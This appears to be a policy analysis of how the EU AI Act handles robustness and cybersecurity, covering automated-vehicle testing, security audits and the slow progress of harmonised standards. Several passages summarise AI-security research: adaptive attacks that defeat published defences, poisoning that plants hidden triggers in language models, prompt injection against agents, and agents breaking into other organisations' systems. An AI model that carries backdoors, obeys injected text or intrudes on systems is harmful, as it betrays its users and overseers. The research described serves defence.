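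The misclassification started the events that led to Herzberg's death, but it did not make her death inevitable. If the software had kept her earlier positions, or if the Volvo system had been on, the car might have braked in time or hit her more slowly. This supports the view that safety depends on the whole system.

The crash also shows the weakness of human oversight, a popular control. Becic's slides describe human drivers as poor monitors of automation and list several crashes in which an inattentive driver failed to notice the car's mistake. A provider that relies on human oversight to catch a model's errors should therefore test whether people catch them. Nobody attacked the Uber car, so under the Act's division this was a failure of robustness.

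### How the AI Act reaches cars

Article 15 does not apply directly to carmakers. A new type of car needs type approval, in which an authority checks it against EU and United Nations technical rules before it goes on sale. The AI Act amends Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, the main EU laws on vehicle approval and safety, to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 will therefore affect cars only through those later rules, and the wording "take into account" gives the Commission some freedom over how closely to follow it.

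Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, point out that the term "safety component" is hard to apply to automated cars. EU machinery law uses it for parts that a machine can run without, such as an emergency stop. In an automated car, nearly every AI component that matters for safety is also necessary for driving. The AI Act's definition more broadly includes any component whose failure endangers people, which could cover most of the car's AI. Fernández Llorca and colleagues wanted regulators to specify which parts count as safety components.

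### What vehicle tests miss

Testers mostly treat the car as a black box. According to Kriston and colleagues, testers observe how it moves in a limited number of traffic situations and rely mainly on methods from mechanical engineering. This worked well for brakes but is less suitable for software that has learned to recognise pedestrians, because testers can't see whether the car stopped for the right reason.

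An emergency braking test uses a standard dummy on a moving platform. A manufacturer could tune its system to recognise that dummy, and the car might still fail to detect a person with different clothes or an unusual posture. Testers who pick scenes that challenge human drivers may also miss the ones where the car fails, because what is difficult for people is a poor guide to what is difficult for machines.

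Newer rules deal with part of this problem. Patrick Seiniger of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute told the JRC workshop that conventional regulations specify a few precise tests, while newer ones set broad requirements and allow partly random tests. The testing service could choose easy cases at approval, but authorities can later retest cars from the market under other conditions, so manufacturers have a reason to prepare for the full range of conditions.

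Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe weaknesses that ordinary tests would be unlikely to find. Automated cars use models to predict where other road users will go. Researchers changed a person's recorded path by less than 5 centimetres, and a model that had made a reasonable forecast predicted a collision instead. Other researchers altered road scenes until models predicted that cars would leave the road, then found similar real places in Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where a model also failed. These were prediction errors, not crashes, and they do not show how often a car would meet such a scene.

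The evidence on deliberate attacks is harder to interpret. Fernández Llorca and his co-authors rank it on four levels, from a weakness found in an algorithm on a task unrelated to driving to an exploit on a car in traffic. Most of the attacks they list reached only the second level, which is a laboratory demonstration on a driving-related task. They knew of no poisoning incident, and thought the real-world failures of vision systems were probably accidental.

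Attackers may have easier methods, since ordinary security flaws seemed more common in practice. Some attacks might also go unnoticed. Either way, a carmaker has little data for estimating how likely an attack is, and its risk assessment depends on that estimate.

Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University told the workshop that images shown for a fraction of a second had caused two commercial driver-assistance systems to react to objects that were not there. Their remedy was a separate check on whether a detected object looks real, based on its light, context, surface and depth. In their experiments, it recognised 99.4% of cases without a false alarm. The check is outside the original model, but it also consists of neural networks and so could have weaknesses of its own.

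The AI Act requires providers to secure the whole system, but most of the available methods test individual components. Fernández Llorca and his co-authors write that audits of single components do not reliably show how vulnerable the complete system is, and that there is little research on auditing several components together.

### Openness and secrecy in security audits

A good security audit needs more access to the model than most companies would allow. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend full access, so that auditors can imitate the most capable attacker. They want a trustworthy, independent third party to carry out the audit in confidence, because this access would also help a real attacker.

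They also recommend keeping the tests secret, since manufacturers might otherwise adjust their models to pass them. The public would then learn the result without being able to check how the auditor reached it.

Protecting a model from copying creates a similar conflict. A rival can reconstruct a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs, so a provider may limit the number of queries or make the outputs less precise. But post-hoc explanation methods often need many queries, and a customer contesting a decision may want precise figures.

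The best compromise is probably to give different people different information. An auditor could see the whole model, while a rejected borrower could get a short explanation of one decision. The Court of Justice already treats trade secrets in a similar way.

This works only if a competent outsider actually does the audit, and many providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves.

### Models and agents since 2023

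In 2020, Hamon and his co-authors predicted a cycle of attack and defence, and later research on large language models supports the JRC report's caution about securing models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero.

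Poisoning also proved easier than many researchers had assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean data, but this did not protect them. The trigger in the main experiment only made the models produce nonsense, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to more harmful behaviour.

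Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not set a robustness requirement like the one in Article 15. A company that builds a recruitment tool on one of these models is responsible under Article 15 for the whole tool. It usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it has to rely largely on controls around the model.

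Such controls can work for agents, which read documents and take actions on a user's behalf. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed one such agent in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot act, and ordinary software checks each step against fixed rules. In a standard test, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection.

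The result supports the whole-system approach, because it did not require a model that can recognise every attack. But the guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it reports, so a malicious document could still mislead it into writing a false summary. The design is also harder to apply when an agent has to decide what to do next from the text it reads, because fixed rules then have less to check. The water plant has a similar problem when only the model can recognise the pollutant.

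Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph also covers only part of the risk from agents, because it protects the AI system from outsiders. It does not cover agents that break into other organisations' systems, as in the July 2026 incidents. The provider of a high-risk system would have to address that danger through the Act's rules on risk management and human oversight.

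## Do technical standards yet show companies how to comply with the AI Act?

Technical standards so far show companies how to comply only to a small extent. The AI Act relies on these standards to set out how its requirements can be met. By early December 2026, only one appears to have had full legal effect, and it covers how a company organises quality management. Providers had no standard with the same effect for testing whether a system is robust or secure. Hamon and other JRC researchers reviewed the planned standards in 2023, and most of the gaps they found are still open.

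### How a standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies do not have to follow it, but those that do can gain a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume their product meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's FAQ on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

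The quality management standard, EN 18286, shows how the procedure works:

1. The Commission sends a request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects. The European Commission drew up a new request in 2025, after legislators had adopted the final Act.
2. JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, drafts the text. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not write the standards. JTC 21 had taken on EN 18286 as a project by September 2024, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).
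3. National standards bodies run a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. iTeh Standards, a standards retailer, dates the start of this stage to 30 October 2025.
4. The standards bodies vote. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the law. An annex shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.
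6. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the presumption takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date as 14 October 2026.

It took almost three and a half years to get from the first request to the citation.

If there is no cited standard, the provider must still meet the requirement, but it chooses its own methods and describes them in the technical documentation. The water company in the earlier example could apply an ordinary information security standard to its servers, then design its own tests for manipulated sensor readings. An inspector might later find those tests too weak, and the company would have no presumption of conformity to rely on. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe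 this route as harder than applying a standard, and say that companies that want to stay competitive have little choice but to apply one.

Without harmonised standards, some providers lose legal certainty and can also lose the option of assessing their own systems. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a biometric system such as facial recognition may do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications". Otherwise an outside body has to assess the system. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt under Article 41, for example when the standards bodies miss their deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Following them gives a system the same presumption of conformity as following harmonised standards.

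### The 2023 analysis

In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (2023), Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and six colleagues, including Hamon, examined the standards that JTC 21 was then considering. They compared each standard with the requirements in the draft Act and noted any gaps. For each gap, they looked for another existing standard that could fill it or suggested what a future European standard should include.

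Many of the candidate standards came from the international bodies ISO and IEC. This is normal in Europe. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO, and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. Soler Garrido and colleagues were fairly optimistic. They found that the international standards already covered part of what the Act required, but they were relying on JTC 21's plans to fill many of the remaining gaps with European standards that had not yet been written.

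The JRC had published two earlier reviews of AI standards. Stefano Nativi and Sarah De Nigris wrote the first (JRC, 2021). Hamon also co-wrote the second, *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), which looked for useful material in the standards and certification criteria of IEEE, an international engineering association.

### Whose risk does a company manage?

The clearest example of an existing standard that does not fit the AI Act is ISO/IEC 23894, which gives general guidance on managing AI risks. CEN and CENELEC had adopted it as a European standard by June 2025, according to the ETUC newsletter. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in practice usually the organisation's own. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

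The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and every year the software wrongly gives low scores to 2,000 well-qualified people because they have taken career breaks. The company expects one in 1,000 of them to bring a successful claim, at a cost of €20,000 each. Its expected annual loss is

$$2{,}000 \times 0.001 \times €20{,}000 = €40{,}000.$$

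If correcting the software would cost €300,000, a company that looks only at its own objectives might accept the risk. Under the Act, the relevant harm is to the 2,000 applicants, most of whom will never find out why they were rejected. Their not knowing lowers the company's costs without reducing that harm. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, so the company could not leave the software as it is just because few people complain.

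A company could include fair treatment of applicants among its objectives and then use ISO/IEC 23894 successfully. But the standard does not require this, and it could not support a presumption of conformity because it contains guidance rather than requirements. JTC 21 declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC, which the ETUC newsletter attributes to the specific European context.

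### What the 2024 brief added

In October 2024, after the Act had become law, the JRC published a short policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Hamon is not one of its seven authors, but three of them had worked with him on the 2023 analysis. The brief cites that analysis for the finding that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI. Based on this finding, it gives JTC 21 instructions, with priorities for each of the ten subjects.

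| Subject | What existing standards offered | What AI Act standards still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Product safety standards as a model; ISO/IEC standards with different aims | A focus on risks to people, and tests of whether the remedies work |
| Data | ISO/IEC standards that left out several of the Act's concerns | Data checks based on the identified risks; ways to measure representativeness and errors |
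| Record keeping | No specific standard named | A minimum set of information to log, and criteria for choosing events |
| Transparency | A planned ISO/IEC taxonomy | Rules for giving deployers complete and understandable information |
| Human oversight | No specific standard named | Methods for choosing oversight measures and testing them |
| Accuracy | Drafts for some systems, such as computer vision | Criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds |
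| Robustness | Techniques for some types of system | Test conditions and metrics suited to the intended use |
| Cybersecurity | The ISO/IEC 27000 family for ordinary IT; mostly guidance on AI threats | Security objectives and tests that cover attacks on AI |
| Quality management | Some useful clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 | A focus on the product and the Act's duties |
| Conformity assessment | General ISO tools | Procedures for AI, and criteria for assessors' competence |

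According to the brief, existing international standards also did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models themselves, but the standards it did request still have to work for high-risk systems built on those models.

The JRC brief says requirements should be precise and verifiable, but that a general standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds, robustness measures or oversight methods for every system. A standard can instead set out how a provider must choose and justify them. This is sensible, because a tumour detector and a CV filter cannot be held to the same error rate. But even a complete set of standards will then leave many decisions to providers, probably including how much remaining risk is acceptable.

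### Should standards bodies decide questions of rights?

Gornet and Maxwell object to using standards to certify that a system respects fundamental rights. The CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare that they meet EU rules, has long covered product safety, and the AI Act extends this approach to rights. They argue that whether somebody has violated a right depends heavily on the context and that only a court can decide it.

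Suppose recruitment software shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. A standard can specify how to calculate these rates and how large the sample must be. But it cannot set a threshold in advance that determines, for every vacancy, whether the difference is unlawful discrimination or the employer can justify it by the requirements of the job.

They are also concerned about who writes the rules. Industry is the largest group of participants in ISO, whose standards often become European ones. Members of national bodies pay fees. Private organisations draft the standards and private companies often carry out the assessments, yet the Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has also examined whether relying on standards leaves a gap in the protection of fundamental rights,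 and how civil society groups could help fill it.

Secrecy makes the second concern worse. JTC 21 keeps its projects confidential while work is under way, except for the public enquiry. Complainants told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that working documents were closed and that the process did not balance interests properly. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman's office reported that it had asked the Commission to address transparency at the standards bodies. iTeh Standards sells the finished EN 18286 as a PDF.

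Defenders of standards reply that providers need something they can test. An engineer can't test for "appropriate" robustness until somebody specifies the conditions and the measure. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) says that standards make the Act's abstract requirements more prescriptive and can reduce legal uncertainty. Small companies probably benefit most, since they have the fewest resources to interpret the Act themselves. The consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286, also welcomes that standard in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

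Both sides are right about different requirements. Standards work well for logging, documentation and test methods, but poorly for deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell themselves see a role for standards in encouraging good practice. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue under anti-discrimination law. But employers and authorities may mistake the CE mark for proof that the software is fair.

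### Can a cybersecurity standard keep up?

The legal scholar Federica Casarosa has separately raised the concern that cybersecurity standards for AI may prove unreliable. This concern is technically well founded, because EN 18286 took about two years to get from project to citation, while attackers can change their methods in days. A standard that listed approved defences could therefore give a provider a legal presumption of security after attackers had learned to defeat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested.

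Ordinary security standards remain useful for the infrastructure around a model, but they do little to stop someone from poisoning the training data through a public website. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the ISO 27000-series standards relevant to AI.

The JRC brief recommends that a standard set security objectives and require tests of whether the system meets them. Citing the 2023 cybersecurity report that Hamon co-wrote, it recommends setting these objectives mainly for the system as a whole. Such a standard should stay current longer than a list of defences. But a fixed set of tests can also become outdated, so the standard would have to require testers to adapt their attacks to each system. The results would be harder to compare between laboratories but would be better evidence of security.

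### Where the standards stand in late 2026

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning a set of procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring their products. The standard applies to any sector. A provider that follows it can show that it has a proper procedure for testing robustness, but the standard does not include an agreed robustness test.

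The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in 2026, according to iTeh's listing. JTC 21 covers robustness separately, in its work on trustworthiness, and no robustness standard for the Act appears to have reached the Official Journal. The same seems true of standards for risk management, data, human oversight and the other subjects in the table.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the other route to meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The first standard supporting it was published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. But publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

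The number of documents also makes compliance harder. The JRC brief reported 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act, though a small number of European standards were expected to contain most of the requirements. JTC 21 is preparing a guide to how the standards fit together, but according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements and confer no presumption of conformity.

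### Why the deadline moved

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them through the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, according to the ETUC newsletter at the time, companies would have to apply the rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place.

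Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Under the European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months respectively. Late standards were one explicit reason. The recitals also mention delays to common specifications, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

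With fixed dates, companies know when the duties begin, but they lose the safeguard in the original proposal. If the robustness standard is late again, providers will have to comply without it. The regulation calls for the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time but does not guarantee that they will be.

A longer wait for standards also gives companies more time to launch high-risk systems that may never have to meet the Act's new requirements. If a company lawfully puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

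JTC 21 will also have more work, because the regulation requires the Commission to request additional standards for products covered by both the AI Act and other product laws. These should build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, so most of that work cannot be finished until the first set is complete. However, the regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, so many of them may not need every part of EN 18286.

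### Which gaps have closed since 2023?

Quality management is the only one of the ten subjects where the gap has clearly closed. The existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had different goals and definitions from the Act, but providers now have a cited European standard to use instead. It won't be clear how well the new standard works until authorities and assessors start to use it.

The disagreement over what the risk management standard should protect has probably narrowed. JTC 21 chose to write its own standard, and the JRC brief set out the risks it must address. Providers still can't rely on that standard for a presumption of conformity. They can't rely on one for cybersecurity either, where a draft exists, or for robustness, for which Hamon and his co-authors asked for standard tests in 2020.

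Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that CEN and CENELEC announced measures in October 2025 to speed up their work. Even so, EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, which would leave providers no time to apply it before the duties began.
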